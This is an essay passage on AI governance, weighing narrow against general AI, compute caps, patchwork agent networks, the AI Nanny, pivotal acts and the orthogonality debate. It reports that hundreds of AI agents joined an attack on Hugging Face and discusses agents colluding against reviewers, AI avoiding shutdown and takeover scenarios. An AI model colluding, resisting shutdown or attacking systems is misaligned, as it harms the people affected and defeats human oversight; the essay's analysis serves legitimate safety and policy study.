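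Running costs, however, favour specialised systems. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that a frontier model is too expensive for most everyday tasks, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialised models might still cost less. Companies can combine the advantages of both by training one broad model and deriving small specialised ones from it. The market is then full of narrow products derived from a general model, and anyone writing a rule about narrowness has to decide whether to allow that general model.

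Drexler thinks automation will lower *c*, because AI systems will take over more and more of the work of designing, training and testing other AI systems. This would help specialised systems compete, but it would also require a set of development tools that could produce a system for almost any task, which is itself a general capability.

Developers can also produce a broadly capable system without meaning to. Some tasks require so much knowledge of the world that a system trained on them becomes useful for other things. For example, developers trained language models to predict the next word, and the models could then also translate and write code.

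Drexler replies that a system can have broad knowledge without performing a broad range of tasks. A translation system would improve with a deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, and it would still only translate text. He is right about this. However, a company that owns such a system has already paid for the broad knowledge, which is the expensive part. It could then cheaply turn the system into a legal adviser or a chemistry assistant, and only its own decision or a law would prevent this.

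### Specialists joined together

Even if every model stayed narrow, a large enough group of them might collectively have general abilities. Belova and colleagues see this as an advantage of their societies of specialists, which they say would make a single general model redundant. Drexler disagrees with Tomašev and colleagues mainly about whether such a society would also remove the danger.

In Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, AI systems provide services such as designing a circuit or planning a route, and some of them develop new services. These interpret a request, suggest ways to meet it, build and test a system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. AI technology could improve itself very quickly this way, but through a development process that people can inspect, without any single agent rewriting itself. Once the services were comprehensive, they could do everything people wanted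 from an AGI.

Drexler uses curing cancer as an example. A single superintelligent agent with that goal might steal resources or kidnap test subjects, because nothing in the goal rules it out. In the services model, separate systems propose techniques, run experiments, model cells and assess budgets, while doctors, regulators and funders keep the approval powers they have today. None of the systems has the goal of ending cancer by any means. Developers can test each part separately and have rival systems look for flaws in one another's proposals. He concludes that AGI agents would offer "no compelling value" beyond this.

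He doesn't claim that the arrangement is safe in itself. Connected services could behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he asks for more research on how to prevent this. The services could also help someone build an AGI agent on purpose. He expects AGI to be built "unless actively prevented" because so many people want to build it.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from almost the same picture and worry about it. They imagine a request for a financial analysis. An orchestrating agent has a second agent find market news and company filings, a third extract revenue and income from them, and a fourth write code to analyse the trends. The orchestrator then writes the report, which no member of the group could have produced alone. They argue that a network with enough agents and enough skills could do any task that people routinely do, and they call such a network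 a "patchwork AGI". Goertzel has been deliberately working towards something similar with his SingularityNET, a marketplace where AI services can call on one another.

A company can test a single large model before releasing it, but a patchwork of specialised agents has no release date and perhaps no owner. It might grow gradually as shared protocols make it easier for one company's agents to use another's, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Some of its parts may be people, if the network sets the objectives and hires humans for narrow jobs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone, and for clusters that settle into permanent close cooperation.

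I think the main question is how independent the parts are. Drexler's safeguards need diverse systems, because a reviewer with the same training as the designer is likely to miss the same flaws and has fewer obstacles to colluding. Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility that the agents in a network are copies of one base model, in which case their aims would conflict less. If one broad model is the cheapest source of specialists, many networks could end up like that, and the checks would be weaker than Drexler hopes. Agents from a single developer can cooperate on things nobody asked for. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined in July's attack on Hugging Face.

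Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of defence because they assume each will sometimes fail. They would build safeguards into individual agents, monitor the network and regulate it from outside. They would also run agent markets in an environment isolated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. A person would check outputs before they affect the outside world. Branwen expects competitors to remove this kind of human involvement, so the law would probably have to require it.

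### From chat to agents, 2023 to 2026

The chat models of 2023 were close to what Karnofsky had described. They could discuss nearly any subject, but they mostly produced text for a person to read and use. This was a point in his favour, and it surprised people who had expected such generality to require agency.

Language models have not stayed limited to producing text for a reader. METR estimates how long a task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours, or about two days of a programmer's work. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how much higher the true value is. The tasks are also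 mainly in software, where agents do best.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. So companies are handing work to agents before most of them can show a gain from it. This fits Branwen's prediction of a shift towards agents, but it remains unclear how large their advantage is.

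Chat models became more agentic partly because companies tried to make them so. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that the laboratories are trying to make their models agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. It also says that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not the engineers intend it. The commercial motive is easier to establish, and it matters for policy because a law can stop a company from selling something more easily than it can stop a side effect of training.

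These three years provide much less evidence about truly narrow systems. GenCast still only forecasts the weather, and AlphaFold still only predicts structures. But restraint across the industry did not last. With no rule to stop them, companies built general models and then gave them tools and goals. I take this as good evidence that general AI will arrive if nobody prevents it, but not as evidence about whether anyone could.

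### Rules to keep systems narrow

The most developed proposal is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. He argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that a system with only one or two of these can be very useful and still manageable. AlphaFold is highly capable in one field but pursues no goals of its own, and a self-driving car acts alone but only drives. Aguirre would not allow systems that are high in all three, but he would allow much that a strict policy of narrow tools would forbid, including a knowledgeable general assistant that doesn't act by itself.

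He proposes to enforce this partly by legally limiting computing to 10²⁷ operations (single arithmetic steps) for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Companies would also have to report large uses of computing power, and developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody could show negligence.

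*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build institutions that can handle it. The plan relies more on banning particular abilities. Developers could not build AIs that improve other AIs or that can break out of their environment, and large projects would need a licence.

Limits on computing and bans on particular abilities compensate for each other's weaknesses. Regulators can count training operations before a model exists, but they can't tell from the count whether the model will be narrow. A general chatbot trained just under the limit would be legal, and engineers could later turn it into an agent with ordinary software and very little extra computing. Bans on abilities address the danger directly, but an inspector may only discover a forbidden ability once the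 model has it. Neither approach deals easily with many systems working together. A limit on the computing used to run a system would cover a large collective in one company's data centre, but perhaps not the same collective spread over a thousand owners, each well within the law.

### How a computing cap would bind, and for how long

The computing that goes into a training run is

total operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds.

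If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a cluster of 100,000 would reach the cap of 10²⁷ operations in about 290 days. The company would then have to stop, and buying more chips would only make it reach the cap sooner. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. At that rate, a company now training at a tenth of the cap would reach it in about 20 months.

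They break the growth of AI's resources into three yearly factors. Hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three, or six on some recent estimates. With the lower figure for algorithms, these multiply to about 11 a year. A cap on operations cancels the effect of hardware and investment on the largest run, but does not limit better algorithms. After *t* years, a run at the cap can therefore achieve what would have taken 3ᵗ × 10²⁷ operations at the start.

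The table shows how this affects a fixed cap. The chip columns give the number of today's chips that could train a model in 290 days as good as the one that needed 100,000 chips at the start.

| Years after the cap | Gain from algorithms at 3× a year | Chips needed | Gain from algorithms at 6× a year | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33,000 | 6 | 17,000 |
| 3 | 27 | 3,700 | 216 | 460 |
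| 5 | 243 | 410 | 7,776 | 13 |

A model that needed ten times the permitted computing when the cap took effect would become legal after about two years at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one. Cost is an even weaker barrier, because chips also get cheaper. If the cost of training falls by a factor of 4.5 each year (1.5 × 3), a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $540,000 in five years.

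These are extrapolations, and Genewein and colleagues stress how uncertain each factor is. The cap might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers found many past improvements while their budgets were growing quickly, and some methods show their value only in large experiments. But I wouldn't count on this slowdown to keep a fixed limit effective, since researchers could still legally run thousands of smaller experiments.

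Regulators could respond by lowering the cap. To cancel threefold annual progress, they would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level every year, bringing it to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations after five years. Each cut would restrict more harmless work and be harder to enforce.

### Verification and defection

Large training runs are hard to hide at first. A hundred thousand chips draw well over a hundred megawatts, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so governments could track them from the factory. Aguirre would also build controls into the chips, so that they report their location and stop working unless their permission is renewed. A developer could try to split a run among many smaller sites, but a register of chips would still show who owned them.

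The table shows why sceptics aren't satisfied. Inspectors can find a site with 100,000 chips, but nobody could find every group of 410, and many of those chips would have been sold before any controls existed. The best reply is that a cap is only meant to provide more time. *A Narrow Path* treats its ban as a 20-year breathing space. On the figures above, though, computing limits alone would become hard to enforce long before the 20 years were up, and the ban would then depend mostly on the licensing system and the prohibitions on certain abilities.

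Defection is the more basic objection, because even a perfectly verifiable rule fails if a powerful state prefers to break it. In the discussion under Karnofsky's essay, one reader compared agent AI to the atomic bomb, which no agreement among scientists could have prevented. Another answered that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, a weapon designed to maximise fallout. The first reader replied that a weapon that destroys everyone benefits nobody, while AI could also bring something priceless.

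The incentive to defect depends on what people think they would win. Aguirre argues that a state racing to superintelligence would lose power to the machine. If leaders believed him, a secret project would look more like the cobalt bomb, and they would have little reason to start one. If they expect to stay in control, they have a strong reason to start one, and every new agent that does profitable work without trouble will make that expectation more plausible. International efforts to slow frontier AI development have to contend with both beliefs.

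Karnofsky's answer to the race for power also counts against the argument for building a well-designed AGI first. He thought that a programmer who unleashed an agent to get ahead of rivals would already be ignoring ordinary caution, and so would be unlikely to slow down to use someone else's theory of safe design. He said the remedy was security against people launching unsafe agents. A careful project still has to finish before the reckless ones and then somehow stop them or protect everyone from them, or else it needs much the same enforcement as the cap.

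## Whether a general AI is needed as protection

Some advocates of general AI doubt that any treaty could hold back every reckless project, and conclude that only a friendly general AI could. They make a similar argument about engineered diseases and other weapons that small groups may one day be able to make. If they are right, a society that used only specialised systems would be in danger, however useful those systems were.

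### Which danger comes first

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that superintelligence, if it goes well, could protect people from molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that could assemble almost anything, including weapons, molecule by molecule. He assumed that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that risk anyway. If nanotechnology comes first, people will have to survive it without superintelligence's help and then face the risk from superintelligence as well. He concluded that the overall risk seems lowest if developers create superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

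Suppose nanotechnology has a chance *n* of ending civilisation without superintelligence to help prevent it, and superintelligence has a chance *s* of doing so whenever it arrives. The chance of surviving both is 1 − *s* if superintelligence comes first and (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*) if nanotechnology does. With *n* at 10% and *s* at 20%, the chances are 80% and 72%. But this assumes that *s* is the same either way. If researchers used the extra years to cut *s* below about 11%, it would be safer for superintelligence to come second. The nanotechnology that Bostrom feared in 2003 still doesn't exist 23 years later, so a hurried project then would have taken a large risk to avoid a danger that wasn't close.

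Yudkowsky made a similar case in a 2008 book chapter. He suggested comparing two dangerous technologies by asking whether each would help people deal with the other. He argued that a friendly AI would help a great deal with nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology wouldn't help anyone make an AI friendly and might supply enormous computers that let people build AI with less understanding of what they were doing. He also doubted that ordinary defences would arrive in time, because weapons tend to come first. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion.

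He also argued in the chapter that deliberately limited AIs could not protect anyone. Laws that most developers obey are enough when a lawbreaker can do only local damage. But if one superintelligence could overpower everybody, a single developer who broke the law could cause a catastrophe, and any number of well-behaved limited systems would make the world no safer unless they could stop that superintelligence. However, if the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence pulled far ahead of all others, one friendly AI would be enough, provided it was the first to pass that threshold.

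Yudkowsky thought a sharp jump of this kind was likely. Frontier models have improved quickly since 2023, but several companies have stayed so close that the lead keeps changing, and nobody has gained the decisive advantage the argument depends on. He could reply that AI has not yet reached the threshold. Even so, a project that hoped to protect the world by being first would now have to beat several close competitors.

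### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel proposed a less ambitious protector. He thought nobody knew how to build an AI that would stay friendly while making itself vastly more intelligent, and that nobody could stop technology from advancing. He expected China and Russia to see an opportunity if the United States gave up AI and synthetic biology. So he suggested building a general AI, the "Nanny", to keep order for a limited time while people worked out how to create a superintelligence safely. This was a plan for delay, although he now wants to move faster. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) even considers using the Nanny to prevent superintelligence forever.

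The Nanny's intelligence would be "as far above humans as humans are above apes", which Goertzel counts as only mildly superhuman. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world and would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automated systems in buildings. Its programmers would give it an explicit set of goals and a procedure for choosing whatever actions it calculated would best achieve them. The goals would tell it to:

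- leave its own goals alone, and not increase its own intelligence quickly;
- hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- help to end disease, involuntary death, and shortages of things like food, water and housing;
- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
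- stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misunderstood its goals.

Goertzel's main worry was that as technology advances, people need less money, skill and intelligence to do a given amount of damage. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists, first with the tools of the time and then with those of twenty years later. He expected governments to fall further behind in monitoring such groups. A Nanny that could see everything would stop them before they finished a weapon, and would also stop anyone building an unsafe AI.

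He admits that 200 years is arbitrary. People could launch the Nanny again if they still hadn't worked out how to build a safe superintelligence by then. If they worked it out after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, but he thinks they would be living well in the meantime.

The handover fits badly with the rest of the design, because preparing a successor would require researchers to experiment with AIs that might surpass the Nanny, the technology most likely to threaten its control. Goertzel expects the Nanny to recognise threats because it would be so much more intelligent than the people it supervised. That is a good reason to think it could supervise the researchers, but not an AI more intelligent than itself.

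Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, raised a more basic objection. According to the online encyclopaedia entry *Nanny AI*, they argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly AI. To obey the rule about majorities, for example, the Nanny would have to work out what billions of people would think of a plan if they understood it, and give their judgement more weight than anything the plan would achieve. Programmers who could reliably get an AI to do this would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

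Goertzel had answered a version of this objection. He thinks the hardest part is keeping an AI's goals intact while it repeatedly rewrites itself, and the Nanny avoids this by not rewriting itself. Bostrom gives another reason to expect stable goals: an AI with a goal has no reason to give itself a different one. But stability also preserves any mistake in the original goals. Goertzel concedes that there is no perfect way to specify them. He relies partly on instructing the Nanny to accept correction, but it might misinterpret that instruction too. He considers the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw just after the launch, but offers no remedy for it.

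His reply also depends on the kind of AI. He expected general AI to come from systems with explicit goals, such as his own OpenCog, and thought it would be harder to make a Nanny from a system whose designers only weakly understood how it worked. Today's frontier models are like that. Developers influence their behaviour through training and written instructions, but can't read a list of goals from the network. So by Goertzel's own reasoning, turning one of these models into a Nanny would be harder than he hoped.

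### Policing with narrow AI

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on catastrophic risks, agrees that the world may need temporary protection of this sort, but thinks a superintelligent Nanny would be too hard to control. He proposes an "AI police" built from narrow AI. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It would then watch everyone who might create an unauthorised general AI, predict their actions, and stop them. Turchin sees China's use of surveillance against ordinary crime as a more limited version of this.

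The advantage is that nobody would have to align a superintelligence. But prediction on this scale would produce an enormous number of false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people are working on a dangerous AI, and the system identifies all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Among eight billion people, it would flag about eight million innocent people, or 8,000 for every guilty one.

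The police could instead watch only people who owned large numbers of advanced chips. That would be far more practical, but like a computing cap, it would become less effective as better algorithms let dangerous projects use fewer chips. Turchin's first step is even more worrying, because other nuclear powers would have strong reasons to sabotage or attack a rival that was about to gain a decisive advantage. Relying on a narrow system might therefore avoid the alignment problem but lead to war.

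### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that no system weak enough to be safe could protect the world from other AIs. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He concludes that the leader has to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", an action that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI models. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would need.

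He argues that "There are no pivotal weak acts." An AI that wrote good scientific arguments on social media might be safe, but it wouldn't stop a determined rival. To destroy every GPU, an AI might have to design nanomachines and send them into a complicated, unpredictable world, and an AI that could do that could also kill everyone. Developers couldn't give it only the harmless part of this ability, just as they couldn't build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. They could train it on safe tasks and hope its good behaviour carried over to the dangerous one, but they couldn't rehearse the dangerous task a thousand times, because people would notice the first failure.

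His main evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and nobody has found one. That counts against any single act being both safe and sufficient. But controls on chip factories, better computer security and faster vaccine production, though each far short of a pivotal act, could together make a dangerous AI much harder to build and less harmful if somebody built it.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first company to develop a safe AGI must attack the others. He argues that such a company will probably have other surprising abilities well before it has an AGI, and that it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate everybody.

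Critch also argues that planning a pivotal act is harmful even if nobody carries it out. People who join such a project would have to accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and as the team grew they would start to distrust one another. Other companies would hear of the plan, perhaps from staff who changed jobs, and fear for their property and physical safety, which would make them race harder and take more risks. If the team obtained a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

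He doesn't object to humanity having the means to shut down an out-of-control AI. He would like humanity to develop devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse, for use in emergencies, but he doesn't want AGI companies to plan and build them. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many separate acts. He expects this to require more coordination than a single act but carry less extreme risk.

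Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded impossible in real life. He challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research (experiments that make germs more dangerous) banned first, which ought to be much easier. One reader of Critch's essay said that people who favour pivotal acts have considered governments but have little hope of persuading them. In May 2025 the United States suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments. That shows a government can act on such a risk, though it falls far short of a worldwide ban.

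Critch's point about fear would still need an answer even if the pessimists are right about governments. A company that intends to destroy its rivals' computers gives those rivals, and the states that protect them, a reason to act first, and that reason gets stronger as the plan becomes more credible.

### From building a protector to seeking a halt

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) once hoped to build the protector itself. It was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute to create a friendly superintelligence. At the end of 2020 it announced that its main research effort of the previous few years had largely failed. In a January 2024 strategy statement it made policy and public communication its priorities, and it now wants an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

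MIRI gave two main reasons for the change. It thought alignment research was moving too slowly to succeed before somebody built a superintelligence, and after ChatGPT's release it found the public and policymakers much more willing to discuss the danger. Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, had thought the new strategy nearly hopeless. He wrote in his 2008 chapter that giving up a technology tends to require an impossible degree of unanimity.

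*AGI Ruin* argues that if all the powerful developers held back, this would only delay general AI unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. A cap on training runs alone would not be enough. Yudkowsky now hopes that people would use a halt to enhance human intelligence, and that the enhanced researchers would solve alignment. In 2008 he argued against relying on this because he expected AI to arrive first, but a long enough halt would remove that obstacle.

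MIRI can still believe that a friendly superintelligence would protect people from almost everything. But it rejects the conclusion that one should be built soon, because it doesn't think anyone knows how to make it friendly.

### Defences that already exist

Goertzel wanted protection from terrorists and synthetic viruses as well as from rival AIs. There is some evidence on how well much weaker systems can defend against ordinary human attackers. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for software that finds and repairs security flaws in open-source programs without human help. The entrants' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

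The finalists combined general language models with specialised tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. The general models were useful for reading unfamiliar code and writing repairs, so the result doesn't wholly favour specialised systems. But these were 2025 models working on a well-defined task, and they didn't need control of anything beyond the code.

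The same ability helps attackers, because people have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. An attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed, but defenders can search their own code before they release it. OpenAI gives only trusted testers access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, which could help preserve that head start. The attack on Hugging Face shows how fragile this arrangement is, since OpenAI's own models carried it out.

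In biosecurity, specialised AI has exposed a weakness in the screening of DNA orders, and better specialised software has repaired most of it. *AGI Ruin* describes a hostile AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that make biological molecules to order, then persuades someone to mix the products. Many DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous genes. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could turn 72 dangerous proteins into more than 70,000 variants, many of which got past the screening software. After software updates, screening caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The team didn't make any of the proteins, so it couldn't tell how many would have worked, and screening can't stop orders to suppliers that don't use it.

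These defences would be of little use against a hostile superintelligence, and a friendly one might be the only protection. But this is a reason to build a friendly one first only if people can't prevent the hostile one by other means. The strongest argument for general AI as protection therefore depends on a halt failing. Engineered diseases could kill millions without any further progress in AI. A general AI might develop defences against them faster, but it is much harder to show that only a general AI could provide adequate defences.

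### Who would hold the power

Even if the protector worked, its owners might use it for themselves. Bostrom warned that the creators of a superintelligence might design it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. Goertzel accepts that installing an AI Nanny would require either more cooperation between powerful governments than exists today or one group acting without anyone else's permission. He thinks both are conceivable.

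He also considers the worry that the Nanny's developers would secretly program it to obey them. He answers partly that they would be afraid to, because anyone who suspected them might torture them for the password. But developers with a secret password could use the Nanny to protect themselves, and innocent developers would face the same danger if people wrongly suspected them. His better answer is to build the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process, an idea he has since developed into proposals for decentralised ownership. Openness would make a hidden command easier to detect, though it would also show everyone how to build a Nanny without the restrictions.

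Goertzel admits that the idea is odious, and compares it to government, which he also finds odious but necessary. But voters can remove a government, people can overthrow a dictator, and dictators die. The Nanny would control the robots and the surveillance for up to 200 years, and would prevent anyone from developing the technology to resist it. The closest thing to an election would be the rule against actions that a strong majority would oppose, but the Nanny would apply that rule itself, by predicting people's opinions instead of counting their votes. The rule also wouldn't protect a minority that most people were happy to see mistreated.

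Turchin's AI police would leave human officials in charge, so a later government could in principle dismantle the system. But a system that could find every secret AI project could also find every opposition group, and the officials running it would decide which groups to look for.

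## Whether an AI that understands more would behave better

Goertzel's Nanny would have to predict what most people would think of a plan before acting on it. An AI that could do this would understand people extremely well, and some researchers expect such understanding to make a general AI safer than the shallower systems now on sale. Some mean that it might cause fewer accidents, others that it might know what its users really want, and others that it might come to care about them. Someone can believe that understanding prevents accidents and still doubt that it makes an AI care about people.

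### Accidents and common sense

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI* that machines need common sense before people can trust them. Marcus told Violante in *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI* that a machine can't weigh the risks of its actions without a concept of "harm", which requires a rich understanding of the world. A self-driving car has to recognise a unicycle on a city street, which may not have appeared in its training, and work out what the rider might do. Marcus wanted research on space, time and causality, which a five-year-old grasps but which he said the systems of 2019 had no way to learn.

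Some harm happens because a system misjudges what its actions will do, and a better model of the world makes such misjudgements rarer. So if two systems have the same aims and powers, the better-informed one should do less accidental damage. In practice their powers differ, because people give more work to a system that makes fewer mistakes, and it can then do more damage in total. A car that has half as many accidents per mile but drives ten times as many miles will have five times as many accidents.

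Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* (2026) argues that the smartest systems are less worrying than "incomplete intelligences", which pursue narrow objectives with access to critical infrastructure and may hurt people because they "don't know any better". Its example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. But ignorance isn't the problem with that AI, because it would have to know that people objected in order to get round them. Teaching it more about the world would only help it make more paperclips.

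He also suggests that a real superintelligence would leave people alone because it would see that it depended on human power stations, chips and technicians. That may be true for a long time, but it protects people only as long as the machine needs them.

### Knowing what people want

Many early warnings about AI resembled stories about genies who grant wishes too literally. One example is Drexler's imaginary agent that kidnaps test subjects to cure cancer. An AI with a good model of people would know that nobody who asks for a cure wants kidnappings, so its users wouldn't have to list everything it mustn't do.

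It would be a real advantage for an AI to understand what people want without being given a full list, because nobody could write one. However, to behave better, the AI would also need to aim at fulfilling those wishes. A con artist, for example, can understand his victims' hopes very well and use that understanding to rob them.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard argument that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Since a search for the best plan can serve any end, he concludes that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. This claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, has minor exceptions. For example, a very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent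 mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent.

A common objection is that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth, if there is one, and act on it. Bostrom replies that it might plan brilliantly but lack whatever else a full grasp of morality requires. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. We can call this man irrational, but he may still be excellent at getting what he wants. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both in theory and as physical machines. In the online draft, he says he wants people who assume a clever enough AI would work out the right morality to give their reasons.

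The philosophers Müller and Cannon argued that a generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals, unlike one that was merely good at achieving them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence must be able to reflect, because by definition it exceeds people in virtually every field. But it might reflect and still keep its goals, because Bostrom's point about stable goals also applies to it. A paperclip maximiser can foresee that a kinder version of itself would make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason not to change.

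Bostrom allows that an agent might change its goals if it already wanted to become more compassionate, or if doing so would make others trust it more. The counterexamples in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) depend on the AI's environment. They refute the claim that every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, but not the weaker claim that almost every combination is possible in some environment. Social pressure might therefore improve an AI's goals if others can inspect those goals and are strong enough for their opinion to matter, though a superintelligence would have less reason to care what people thought of it.

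### Why harmless goals may not be enough

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to doubt that most possible goals for an AI would be harmless, because many different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. An agent usually achieves less once switched off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has reasons to gain resources, improve its abilities, and stop others from changing its goals. Omohundro (2007) had already described such tendencies in *The Basic AI Drives*, and expected them in advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

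Bostrom argues that even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips would have a reason to keep acquiring resources after making them. It could use those resources to keep checking its count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cares about. Suppose it starts with a 1% doubt about the count, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. After three checks the doubt is 0.001%, and more checks would shrink it further but never to zero.

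The thesis concerns what an agent has reason to do, and those reasons can be weak. Bostrom notes that an agent with powerful competitors, or without easy ways to acquire resources, may not find it worthwhile to expand. The paperclip example also depends on an agent that compares every option by a single measure and always takes the best, which Goertzel thinks is not how real minds work.

### Whether care comes with intelligence

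In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He accuses them of treating intelligence as pure mathematical optimisation, separate from the bodies, experiences and relationships that shape actual minds. He expects a mind that can repeatedly improve itself to become more complex and adaptable, and he thinks a mind that deeply understands the universe is unlikely to stay stubbornly fixed on a single goal.

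Goertzel accepts that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could "in theory" have arbitrarily stupid values. He also conceded this in 2012, in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, but asked "who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" as an alternative to orthogonality, which holds that intelligence and goals are linked in practice.

So he and Bostrom disagree less than it appears. Bostrom says in a footnote that his orthogonality thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The thesis rules out the idea that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it doesn't show that an unkind superintelligence is likely. The likelihood depends on how people would build it.

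Goertzel's best argument is that people will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans, rather than pick an AI at random from all possible minds. That makes good values more likely than a random choice would, but the improvement comes from the builders and how they raise the system. The argument gives no reason to expect an AI that starts with worse values to outgrow them.

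His other argument does tie care to intelligence. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to show more compassion, and humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals. But mammals also nurse their young, which probably makes them more caring regardless of intelligence, and octopuses are intelligent but not known for compassion. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a biological argument against orthogonality, that knowledge and values evolved together because both served survival and growth. This is plausible for animals, but if it applied to AI, it would predict an AI that values survival and growth, which is close to what worries Bostrom.

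Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that companies should build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thinks this might be easier than making it care about humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. He suggests that human empathy emerges because people model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves, which is the most efficient way to do it. An AI might develop empathy in the same way.

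This requires the AI to be sentient, to model itself and others in the same way, and to respond to the suffering it models with concern. The last step is the most doubtful, because it is possible to understand what hurts someone without caring, as a torturer does. Later in the interview, Sutskever says that people's social desires seem to be "baked in" by evolution, and that he knows of no good explanation for how evolution did it. If he is right, human concern for others depends partly on a mechanism that intelligence alone wouldn't supply and that nobody yet knows how to copy.

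Patel said another problem was that most sentient beings may eventually be AIs, so a system that cared about all of them might give humans very little weight. Sutskever agreed that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, and said capping the power of the strongest systems would help. He also worried that a powerful enough AI might pursue even a sensible aim so single-mindedly that people would dislike the result.

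### Changing a model's conduct but not its knowledge

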